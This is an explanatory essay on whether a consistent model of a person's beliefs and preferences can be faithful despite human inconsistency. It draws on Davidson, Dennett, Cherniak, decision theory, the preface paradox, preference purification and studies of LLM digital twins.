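# Inconsistent beliefs and values, and whether a consistent model of a person can be faithful

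## Kinds of inconsistency and kinds of faithful model

A model of a person's beliefs and values is a description that lets someone else work out what that person thinks, wants or would choose. Economists fit such models to purchases, and survey researchers fit them to answers. Computer scientists have started to build digital twins, which are language models that use data about one real person to predict that person's answers. Many models of people, especially in economics, are consistent, meaning that they contain no beliefs that contradict each other and put all the options into a single ranking. People don't seem to be like that. They accept claims that cannot all be true, and they choose differently when someone rewords the question. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about whether a consistent model can still be faithful to such a person, partly because "inconsistent"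 and "faithful" each have several meanings.

Joan, an invented example, is 54 and keeps the accounts of a primary school. She tells a pollster that taxes should fall and that the government should spend more on schools, hospitals and buses. She thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food when there is plenty of other food, but she roasts lamb most Sundays. In March she says children ought to look after their parents at home. In June, when another survey asks whether people should have to give up work to care for a parent, she says no. Her father can no longer cook or wash without help, and she has visited two care homes without telling him.

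Joan's beliefs are the things she takes to be true, whether or not she is thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that people can have only a few of their beliefs in mind at once. Her belief system is the whole set of her beliefs and the connections among them. A value is something she treats as worth having, doing or protecting, such as her father's dignity. A preference is narrower, a ranking of one option over another that she shows in a choice or states in an answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts attitudes like these by "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. So a preference cannot be false, and two preferences clash only when Joan cannot satisfy both or cannot fit them into one ranking.

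Values need separate treatment because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on how AI systems should represent values, argues that rankings cannot easily show that someone values honesty because it enables trust. Joan may rank home care above a care home out of duty, or because strangers frighten her father. Her ranking is the same either way, but a care home full of his old neighbours would change her mind only if her reason was his fear of strangers.

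### Five kinds of inconsistency

Beliefs contradict each other logically when they cannot all be true. Joan's views on tax may only appear to do so. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025) describe a long-standing finding that Americans hold "seemingly incoherent" preferences for lower taxes and more public services, but these preferences conflict only if the extra money has to come from taxes and the current budget has none to spare. Welch, in *The "More for Less" Paradox*, surveyed over 900 households in one US state in 1983 and found moderate support for the explanation that people expected savings elsewhere or user fees to cover the cost. Such people may be wrong about public finance without contradicting themselves. Sawulski and Kiełczewska (2025), in *The Public (Mis)Understanding of Fiscal Trade-offs*, describe recent studies in which people who learn about the trade-offs give much more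 coherent answers.

National polls are even weaker evidence about any one person. In AP-NORC's *Many dissatisfied with the government's spending priorities* (2023), 60% of Americans said the government spends too much overall. PBS's *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much* reports a later poll in which about two-thirds said it spends too little on Social Security. Even if the same people had answered both questions, as few as a quarter could have held both views, and they might have wanted to cut something else. Johnston's *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (2022) gives a clearer case of inconsistency, taken from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Carlos has failed his driving test twice and believes, on good evidence, that he will fail again. Because the thought is painful, he also believes that he will not.

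Degrees of confidence can be inconsistent without flatly contradicting each other. Suppose Joan is 70% sure that her father will need a care home within two years, and the same afternoon she puts the chance that he won't at 50%. The two figures should add up to 100%. If she bets according to these estimates, she will pay £70 for a ticket that pays £100 if he needs the home, and £50 for one that pays £100 if he doesn't. She spends £120 and collects £100 whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) credits the idea of such a guaranteed loss to the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

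Preferences have a rule of their own, transitivity: whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Someone can break it and have a good reason for every single choice. In an example from the same encyclopedia article, three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its nicer red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, and in each comparison the other two colours tie. No box comes out on top. (Whether real people choose in circles is a statistical question, because anyone who chooses a little at random will produce some circles by accident.)

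Joan says eating lamb is wrong but eats it anyway. This counts as inconsistency because people expect beliefs to guide action. According to the *Belief* article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing something typically causes a person to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. Since action also depends on desires, Joan may sincerely think eating lamb is wrong and still eat it because she wants to. Silence is no better than action as evidence of what someone believes. The article gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps that view private.

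Context-dependence means that a person's answers or choices change with the wording, the setting or the method of asking. Response instability means that the same person answers the same question differently on another occasion. Prospect's *Taxing questions* compares British polls that show how much wording can change the overall results. When offered a simple choice, people favoured tax cuts by 54% to 40%, yet 57% said they would pay higher taxes for a better health service.

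### Why a different answer need not be inconsistent

Joan answered different questions about parents in March and June. She can think that children ought to care for their parents and also that nobody should have to lose a job over it. Even if she had given opposite answers to the same question, she might have changed her mind or lied to one of the interviewers.

Choices raise the same difficulty. The economist Amartya Sen described a diner who takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. Under the usual axioms these choices are inconsistent, because adding a second apple should not reverse the diner's preference between taking an apple and taking nothing. But the diner is just too polite to take the last apple. In Sen's other example, a guest accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice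 of tea or cocaine, because the guest has learned something about the acquaintance from the offer. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, showed how to fit the apple case into standard theory. For each menu, the modeller lists the options that a norm forbids, then checks whether the person chose the best of the rest. The tea case needs a different repair. The modeller describes the outcomes more finely, so that "tea in a house with cocaine" and "tea in a house without it" count as different outcomes. Both repairs are reasonable, but a modeller who may add a norm or split an outcome whenever two choices clash will never find anyone inconsistent, and calling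 a person consistent is then uninformative. The modeller needs independent evidence that the diner cares about manners.

### The preface paradox

Some inconsistency remains however charitably we interpret people, and some of it looks sensible. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Because readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, he also believes that at least one statement in the new one is false. He knows that these beliefs cannot all be true.

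Suppose the book makes 1,000 claims, each independent of the others, and the author is 99.9% sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. He should therefore be 63% sure that the book contains an error. With 7,000 claims he should be about 99.9% sure of an error, which is as sure as he is of any single claim. (Independence matters here. If the claims all stood or fell together, he could be 99.9% sure of the entire book.)

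The author's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. The inconsistency appears only when someone converts them into all-or-nothing beliefs, for instance by counting anything at or above a threshold as a belief. Henry Kyburg had made the same point with a lottery in 1961, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts. If there are 100 tickets and one winner, a threshold of 99% lets someone believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win. Kyburg denied that someone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q must rationally believe "p and q". On his view, the author holds beliefs that cannot all be true but never believes a contradiction. Makinson, by contrast, tentatively concluded that each belief is rational but the collection is not, so an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change it.

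One objection to Kyburg is that philosophical paradoxes are themselves small sets of plausible claims that cannot all be true. If such sets are tolerable, it is hard to see why anyone should try to solve a paradox. The reply on Kyburg's behalf is that people can tolerate a conflict spread across a thousand claims, but not one among four. That seems right, but it means that the preface paradox can excuse only an inconsistency spread across a large belief system, not one like Carlos's about his driving test.

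### Why a modeller cannot simply store contradictions

If sensible people hold inconsistent beliefs, a model could list them all, contradictions included, but it could not usefully draw conclusions from them by classical logic, in which a contradiction entails every sentence. Suppose the list for Joan contains both "eating lamb is wrong" and "eating lamb is not wrong". The first implies that either eating lamb is wrong or Joan's father is an admiral, because an "or" statement is true whenever one side is. The second rules out the left-hand side, so Joan's father is an admiral. The same argument works for any other sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces this argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. It also describes the modern version of the problem, in which databases pick up inconsistent entries from typing errors or multiple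 sources. These contradictions generate spurious answers, and no general algorithm can find them all.

A model can include a person's contradictory beliefs without implying every other claim. One way is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't have that effect. A theory can then be inconsistent without being, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, "incoherent, or absurd". Physicists arguably reasoned in a similar way with Bohr's model of the atom, which contradicted the equations it relied on. A modeller can also store probabilities, or divide the beliefs into fragments, sets that each guide the person only in some situations. The simplest fix is to store reports of the beliefs. "Joan believes that eating lamb is wrong" and "Joan believes that eating lamb is not wrong" can both be true, so storing both creates no contradiction.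 But these reports imply little else about Joan until someone adds an account of which belief she acts on and when.

### Three kinds of faithfulness

A model has predictive faithfulness when it gives the same answers and makes the same choices as the person. It has structural faithfulness when its attitudes connect and conflict with one another in the same ways as the person's. It has endorsed faithfulness when it represents what the person would stand by after reflection.

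A table of Joan's past answers would predict her quite well, including on lamb, but it would have no structure. If her view on taxes rested on a belief in government waste, an audited budget with no waste in it would force her to give something up. Only a model that contains this connection would show which of her views the budget puts in doubt. An endorsed model may differ from both. If Joan would give up lamb after a month's thought, the endorsed model will predict that she doesn't cook it, and will be wrong most Sundays. An endorsed model may also be inconsistent, since she might think about her father for a month and still be torn.

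How far a model's structural accuracy is separate from its predictive accuracy depends on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that a belief is something stored in the mind, so two people could behave identically and still differ in what is stored. Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, so a model that matched everything Joan would do in every possible situation would have nothing left to get right about her beliefs. No real model comes close to that, so in practice, on either view, a model can be accurate in one way and not the other.

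*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a digital twin can match a person at one level but not at another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that one well-known set of twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy. That is about 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own earlier answers, which implies a rate of about 82%. The same twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists "hyper-rationality" among the distortions it found.

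### The argument at issue

The argument against consistent models is that people are inconsistent and a faithful model copies what it models, so a consistent model of a person is unfaithful.

Whether the argument works depends on the kind of inconsistency and the kind of faithfulness. If Joan's answers only vary with the wording of the question, a consistent model that takes the wording as an input can predict all of them. But if she actually holds contradictory beliefs, a model without the contradiction misrepresents the structure of her beliefs. To apply to endorsed faithfulness, the argument also needs the premise that the inconsistency would survive reflection.

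Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied systems that ask a language model how much a person would pay for various things and then fit a single utility function (a numerical score for every option) to the replies. They found that no single function could faithfully summarise the replies, which shows that a model's consistency can come from the fitting rather than the data. Because the replies were a language model's guesses about people, the result does not show whether people themselves have such a function.

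Philosophers, psychologists and economists have given four main answers to the argument. The first is that having beliefs and values requires a good deal of consistency, so a model full of contradictions would not be a model of anyone's mind. The second is that people have consistent preferences but make mistakes, and a faithful model recovers the preferences by removing the mistakes. The third is that one mind contains several sets of beliefs, so a faithful model needs several parts, each of which may be consistent. The fourth and most sceptical is that people construct their values when someone asks for them, so a model has nothing stable to copy. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) describes how economists and psychologists have used apparent inconsistencies between people's choices and the prices they state to suggest that people construct their values in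 this way.

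## The view that beliefs and values require consistency

Donald Davidson argued that a creature whose attitudes mostly contradicted one another would have no beliefs or values. If he was right, nobody could build a faithful model of a thoroughly inconsistent person, because no such person could exist. Davidson reached his view by asking how anyone could find out what a complete stranger thinks.

### Radical interpretation

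Radical interpretation is Davidson's term for the task of a linguist trying to understand people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. She can watch what they do and can usually tell when someone sincerely accepts a sentence, but she has no dictionary and doesn't know what any sentence means.

Suppose a linguist is studying an unfamiliar language. On a wet morning, a woman looks outside and says something, which the linguist guesses means "it is raining". But she might have said "it is sunny" and been wrong about the weather. The linguist can't work out what the sentence means without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what the sentence means. In *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe Davidson's solution, which is to hold beliefs steady while studying meaning. The linguist assumes that people are usually right about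 the weather in front of them. If they accept the sentence on wet days and reject it on dry ones, it probably means that it is raining.

Next she notices a short word, "ka". People who accept a sentence nearly always reject the same sentence with "ka" in front of it, so she translates "ka" as "not". If they had regularly accepted both, she would have had no reason to think that "ka" meant "not", or that they were contradicting themselves. This seems to me the best argument for the view, since it means that an interpreter can identify contradictions only among people who mostly avoid them. W. V. Quine, whose work Davidson built on, made a similar point about English. *Gullible Yet Intelligible* (O'Brien, 2006) recounts his view that when someone answers "yes and no", we assume they are taking the question in two senses.

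The woman then puts a cloth over her head and goes out. She may believe it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe it is sunny and want some shade. So the linguist has to work out the woman's beliefs, desires and meaning together, adjusting each guess until her words and actions make sense as a whole. In her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell explains that he considered desire the most basic attitude in this process. He also thought that understanding someone requires shared values as well as shared beliefs. The linguist can discover that these people value something strange only after she has found much that they and she both value.

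Davidson called the linguist's assumptions principles of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides them into coherence, which concerns how the person's attitudes fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how well they fit the world. Davidson held that to have beliefs just is to be open to this kind of interpretation, so he took charity to be more than a rule of thumb for guessing at beliefs that people have anyway.

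One reason for this view is that a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a man in a bar who phoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the answer was no. Suppose the man also thought that all birds have feathers and wings, and that rabbits have neither. The more such beliefs he had, the less sense it would make to say that he thought rabbits were birds, and the more likely it would be that he meant something else by "bird".

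Even if Davidson is right that an interpreter may have to assume that people are coherent, it doesn't follow that they are. A detective may have to assume that the witnesses are honest, but they could still be lying. Davidson can answer that nothing about a person's beliefs is hidden from an interpreter who has seen all the evidence. Representationalists will reject that answer because, on their view, the mind might store contradictions that no interpreter could detect.

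### What a representation theorem shows

Davidson had a mathematical precedent for solving for several unknowns at once. In 1926 Frank Ramsey showed how to work out both how confident a person is in her beliefs and how much she wants things, from only her choices between gambles.

Ramsey's method of measuring a person's desires and beliefs assumes at every step that their choices are consistent. Suppose Joan would rather win a holiday than a coat, and is offered two gambles on a coin toss: the holiday on heads and the coat on tails, or the other way round. If she has no preference between the gambles, and doesn't care about the coin itself, she must think heads and tails equally likely. Ramsey could then use the coin to measure her desires. If she would be just as happy with a bicycle for certain as with either gamble, she values the bicycle halfway between the coat and the holiday. Once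 he had measured her desires, he could use her other bets to measure how likely she thinks other events are.

If someone's choices obey certain axioms, a utility function can describe them. A result of this kind is called a representation theorem. In the simplest version, there are finitely many options and two axioms: the person can compare any two options (ties are allowed), and her preferences are transitive. We can then give each option a number so that she prefers whichever has the higher number.

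John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this to gambles with known probabilities by adding two more axioms. The continuity axiom is that if Joan prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The independence axiom is that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B. Anyone who obeys all four axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Leonard Savage later proved a theorem in which the probabilities are also derived from the choices, as in Ramsey's method.

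Suppose Joan most wants her father to stay in his own house with a paid carer, would next like him to live with her, and least wants him to move to a care home. A modeller can give the carer a value of 100 and the care home a value of 0. If Joan thinks having him live with her is exactly as good as a 70% chance of the carer and a 30% chance of the care home, that option has a value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The modeller can now predict choices she has never faced. An even chance of the carer or the care home has a value of 50, so she should turn it down if her father could live with her instead.

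Now suppose that Joan prefers the carer to having her father live with her, prefers having him live with her to the care home, and prefers the care home to the carer. A utility function must give the preferred option in each pair a higher number, so the carer's number would have to be higher than itself. This is impossible, so no utility function can describe these choices.

Joan's cycle may let a clever trader exploit her, but she still has three preferences, and a modeller can list them accurately. She may also have a consistent ranking of holidays, because the cycle shows only that no single scale covers these three options. The theorems show what consistency makes possible for a modeller, but not that people obey the axioms or that someone who does has a utility function in her head. Davidson's conclusion also depends on his claim that attitudes must largely form consistent patterns to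 count as attitudes.

According to Cavell, Davidson's theory of interpretation drew on the decision theories of Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey and added a theory of meaning. The addition matters because Ramsey's method works only if Joan understands the gambles, and a radical interpreter cannot assume that she does.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by considering how we predict what things will do. Someone taking what he called the physical stance uses the laws of physics, and someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Dennett advises first assuming perfect rationality, with no contradictory beliefs, and then revising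 downwards as the evidence requires.

Dennett argued that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone. In his example, Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her side of the call can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions. The human has noticed a real pattern, and for Dennett beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind.

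This may seem too easy to satisfy. We could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew it wouldn't move, so attributing beliefs and desires to it didn't help us predict this.

Davidson thought that only creatures that communicate with others can have thoughts. Dennett did not require language, and was willing to apply the method to clams and even, half in jest, to thermostats. They also treated contradictions differently. Davidson accepted that Carlos both believes and disbelieves that he will fail his driving test, provided that his mind is divided in a way that keeps the two beliefs apart. Dennett held that when someone seems to have contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. If there is no such fact about Carlos, a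 consistent model of him omits no contradiction, but a model that gives him the opposite belief may be just as good.

### Minimal rationality

Christopher Cherniak argued that nobody could be perfectly rational. In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983), he proposed a weaker requirement, minimal rationality. In his view, to have beliefs, a person must draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from them and remove some of the contradictions among them, but need not do either completely.

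Cherniak gives the example of a man called Smith who holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, that his match is burning, and that he doesn't want to die. He plausibly believes all three but fails to think of them together. A defender of perfect rationality would have to say instead that Smith has stopped believing one of them at that moment. Because people have lapses like this constantly, the defender would also have to say that they keep losing and regaining their beliefs, which is less plausible. Cherniak thought that a failure to think of things together could also explain why some people's preferences run in a circle.

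Cherniak (1988) calculated how hard it is to check a large set of beliefs for consistency in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*. The textbook method is a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. Two independent propositions need four lines, ten need 1,024, and n need 2ⁿ. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true on at least one line.

Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, which allows about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. He took the universe to be 20 billion years old, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer could have checked just under 2 × 10⁴¹ lines since the big bang. A table for 138 propositions has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines. The computer would not have finished, and Cherniak's rough estimate was that an adult has about 100,000 items of general knowledge. (With today's estimate of 13.8 billion years,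 the most it could have managed falls from 137 propositions to 136.)

Much better methods than truth tables exist, and they often work quickly on large problems. For example, if 138 propositions fell into 23 unrelated groups of six, 23 tables of 64 lines each would be enough, for a total of 1,472 lines. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think that none exists. None does if P differs from NP, a conjecture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* discusses. Truth tables also don't account for words like "all" and "some". When beliefs contain such words, Alonzo Church's theorem of 1936 implies that no general method can settle every case, however long it runs. So a view that required complete consistency would require something that no brain could guarantee.

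### Understanding irrational people

Stephen Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, thought that even a weakened link between belief and rationality is wrong about people. He pointed to experiments in which people reason badly and we have no trouble saying what they believe. In one, four envelopes show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. The rule is that an envelope with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and people must say which envelopes to turn over to test the rule. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, but most people choose the vowel and the even number, or just the vowel. In a version using cards with circles, only five of 128 university students were right. Some people who tried this version saw that the card they had ignored broke the rule, agreed that the rule was false, and still insisted that they hadn't needed to look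 at that card.

Stich was arguing against an earlier statement by Dennett that there is "no coherent intentional description" of someone with contradictory beliefs. The experiments are convincing evidence against that statement. They are weaker evidence against Davidson's view, because the people in them understood the instructions, knew what an envelope was and gave reasons for their answers. O'Brien, who also rejects Davidson's view, says that Stich and Cherniak overlook what Davidson says about this background of rationality. People can also do much better on a problem with the same logical form. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people got it right.

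Stich had another explanation of why blatant contradictions make us suspect a mistranslation. He thought we describe people as having beliefs when they are relevantly similar to us. We can imagine getting the envelopes wrong, but not calmly accepting an obvious contradiction. An interpretationist can object that, on this account, a creature that made unfamiliar kinds of mistakes might not count as a believer, even if we could predict it well. But a similar objection applies to Davidson, since his interpreter also judges coherence by her own standards.

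O'Brien tried to imagine people with far more contradictions than any experiment has found. The citizens of Gullible think it right to believe whatever anyone tells them, and mischievous tourists have been telling them falsehoods. They now believe that the world is round and that it is flat. They say they expect no rain but take their raincoats, and they argue that meat is murder but then enjoy a steak. O'Brien argues that we can understand them because we know about their moral code and the tourists.

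O'Brien's example shows that contradictions could be very common, but in it a citizen is aware of at most one of two contradictory beliefs at a time and usually acts on that one. A citizen who expects rain takes a raincoat, knows what it is for and puts it on the right way round. O'Brien concedes that if the contradictions left people too undecided to act, we might no longer be able to say what they believed. So his example counts against a limit on how many contradictions a person can hold, but it still relies on each belief guiding action sensibly while the person has it in mind.

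Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different difficulty. He is a dispositionalist, and he thinks that a person can have some of the dispositions that make up a belief without having the others. Someone may sincerely say a thing without acting on it or feeling surprise when it turns out false. Suppose Joan sincerely tells her brother that their father is safe living alone. But she turns off his gas when she leaves, sleeps with her phone beside her, and isn't surprised when a neighbour rings to say that he has fallen. Schwitzgebel would call this in-between belief, and would say that there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she really believes he is safe.

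If he is right, some apparent contradictions are not pairs of opposed beliefs, which helps the interpretationist. But a consistent list of Joan's beliefs would then misdescribe her, whichever belief it contained. Listing her as 50% sure would also misdescribe her, since someone 50% sure would sound doubtful when talking to her brother, and Joan doesn't. Dennett could reply that he never promised a definite answer in such cases, and that we can describe Joan as a borderline case only because most of her beliefs are not borderline. I think that reply works, but the modeller would still have to record what Joan says and does in different situations.

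### How much inconsistency is too much

None of these philosophers gives a usable figure for how much inconsistency a believer can have. The closest is Dennett's guess that over 90% of a person's beliefs are relevant truths that their experience has made available to them, but that figure concerns truth rather than consistency, and he doubted that anyone could agree on how to count beliefs. Contradictions are no easier to count. If Joan has told one colleague that a meeting is on Tuesday and another that it is on Wednesday, and believed what she said both times, she may have one contradiction or dozens, depending on whether we include everything she has planned around each day.

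A more promising question is which inconsistencies matter. Cherniak set a higher standard for beliefs that a person is thinking about together than for those unused in memory. If Smith had said aloud that his match was burning and that flames ignite petrol, and still seen no danger, we would doubt that he understood his own words. *The Universality of Logic* goes further, arguing against Cherniak that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities.

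Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, treats beliefs as answers to questions. On this account, someone who believes that the meeting is on Tuesday in the library must also believe that it is on Tuesday, because that answers part of the same question. She need not believe everything else that follows from her beliefs, and she has to avoid only blatant inconsistencies. This standard is much more exact than "mostly consistent". But people sometimes fail even undemanding tests when they are tired or upset, and they still have beliefs when they do, so the account would still need a limit on how often someone can fail and count as having beliefs.

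## The view that consistent preferences lie beneath the mistakes

Joan takes whatever is at the front of the school canteen counter, whether that is cake or fruit. Davidson and Dennett could explain why we should treat her as having desires, but they could not tell us whether she prefers cake or fruit. Many behavioural economists think she has a consistent preference between the two, which her choices partly hide. Preference purification means removing the supposed mistakes from a person's choices to recover such preferences.

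The idea is most convincing when someone has a fact wrong. The philosopher Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives the example of Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. A model that gave her a preference for poison would fit her choice but be wrong about her. Even critics of purification accept some cases like this. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy customers who fail to pick the cheapest of several complicated tariffs for the same product, though nobody supposes they want to pay more.

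Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) extended the idea from false beliefs to lapses of attention, reasoning and willpower. They argued that people make bad decisions that they would not make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. If that is right, what Joan would choose without these limits is a better guide to what she wants than what she actually chooses. Sunstein later defended the psychology behind this, writing that it is "psychologically fine to think that choosers have antecedent preferences" which ignorance or bias can stop them from satisfying (quoted in Collins, *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*).

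### How to purify a choice

A modeller has to decide which of a person's conflicting choices to correct, and often this isn't obvious. In one experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. A difference that large looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the sellers valued the mug too much or the choosers valued it too little.

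The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious way to infer a person's rankings from their choices. Suppose the canteen offers two items a day out of cake, fruit and a dry sandwich, and a modeller records what Joan takes. The modeller separates the items from the conditions in which she chooses, such as the layout of the counter, and looks for rankings that hold in all conditions. Joan never takes the sandwich, even when it is in front, so cake and fruit both rank above it. Her choice between cake and fruit depends on the layout, so for now neither ranks above the other. The modeller then discards any choices that Joan made when something interfered with her attention, her reasoning or her self-control. If a pillar hid the fruit whenever the cake was in front, the modeller discards those days. On the remaining days that offered cake and fruit, she could see both and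 took the fruit, so her purified ranking is fruit, cake, sandwich.

In the case without the pillar, Joan saw both items every day, and the method leaves them unranked. Thaler and Sunstein, who made the cafeteria example famous, need a more complete ranking. Their cafeteria manager has to put something at the front, which will influence the customers, and she wants it to be whatever they would judge best for themselves. So for every pair of dishes she might rearrange, there has to be an answer to which one they would judge better.

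Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to calculate the correction. They had in mind a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier, partly conflicting answers about risky treatments. Infante and colleagues applied the method to a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many choose the certain $500,000 first and then the 10% chance of $2.5 million.

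No expected-utility function fits both choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of *a*, and $2.5 million a utility of *b*. Taking the certain money in the first choice requires *a* > 0.89*a* + 0.10*b*, which simplifies to 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*. Taking the bigger prize in the second choice requires 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*.

Economists can describe such people with prospect theory, which replaces each probability with a decision weight. For most people, this weight rises more between 99% and 100% than between 10% and 11%, which can explain the two choices. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would fit a model of this kind to the patient's answers. They would then replace the decision weights with the real probabilities and remove any extra weight on losses, which would produce a consistent ranking of treatments.

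Infante and colleagues ask what mistake the patient is supposed to have made. In Allais's puzzle, the experimenter tells people the probabilities, and they could presumably repeat them correctly. So people who make both popular choices may not have misjudged the odds, even though they behave as if they had.

### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden mainly object that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information, miscalculates and fails to carry out its decisions. The three don't claim that anyone believes this literally. They argue that the method works only if Joan has a capacity for error-free reasoning that would give her a complete and consistent ranking, and that psychology offers no evidence of such a capacity.

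Psychologists can explain what Joan chooses for lunch without assuming she has a true preference. She pays more attention to the items in front, so their attractions count for more when she decides. Calling one distribution of her attention correct and the others mistaken would add nothing to this explanation.

A defender might identify the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, our slow and deliberate thinking, and the shell with System 1, which is fast and automatic. System 2 would then have to be able to rank everything on its own, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. It evolved later, and its main job seems to be to help when System 1 runs into difficulty.

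Even perfect reasoning might not make a person's preferences consistent. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, an ordinary customer with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this information and his values settle which is better, he will choose it. But they may not settle it, since nobody has shown that there must be a formula for trading his health against his pleasure. Like the ordinary customer, he still feels drawn to whichever is displayed in front. If he takes it for that reason, his choice depends on the layout, even though he has broken no rule of good reasoning.

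One response is that a fully rational person must be able to rank every pair of options, so SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. But a modeller would learn nothing about Joan's preferences from a ranking that a perfect version of her had invented. Joan was open to exploitation when her preferences ran in a circle, but that danger doesn't show that people need a complete ranking. Someone who never exchanges what she has for anything else is safe from every trader, even though no fixed ranking of the goods explains her behaviour.

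The objection is persuasive about cake and fruit, but it hardly affects the energy tariffs, where everyone accepts that the cheaper of two identical products is better. So it doesn't defeat purification where people agree on what counts as a mistake. But many of the choices that interest Thaler and Sunstein involve several things a person cares about, with no agreed way to weigh them.

Infante and colleagues offer a more modest account of what the doctor is doing. An economist mapping unemployment may need one home address for each jobseeker, and so has to pick one for somebody who has two, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. Similarly, the doctor may fit a consistent ranking to conflicting answers because she needs one to reach a decision. Infante and colleagues call this regularising the data. A regularised model may be useful and even predict the patient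 well, but its consistency comes from the fitting.

### Replies to the critique

Hausman at first replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) recounts his example of a man who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These ordinary facts seem enough to show that the man would prefer fruit to cake if he were thinking clearly.

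The critics answered that his regret also depends on context. In front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry, he notices his waistline and wishes he had eaten the fruit. In the cafeteria, he thinks that small pleasures and spontaneity also matter. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman's argument works only if the man reasons better at the mirror than in the cafeteria, and the story doesn't establish that. If we asked him which setting reflects his true self, his answer might depend on where he was.

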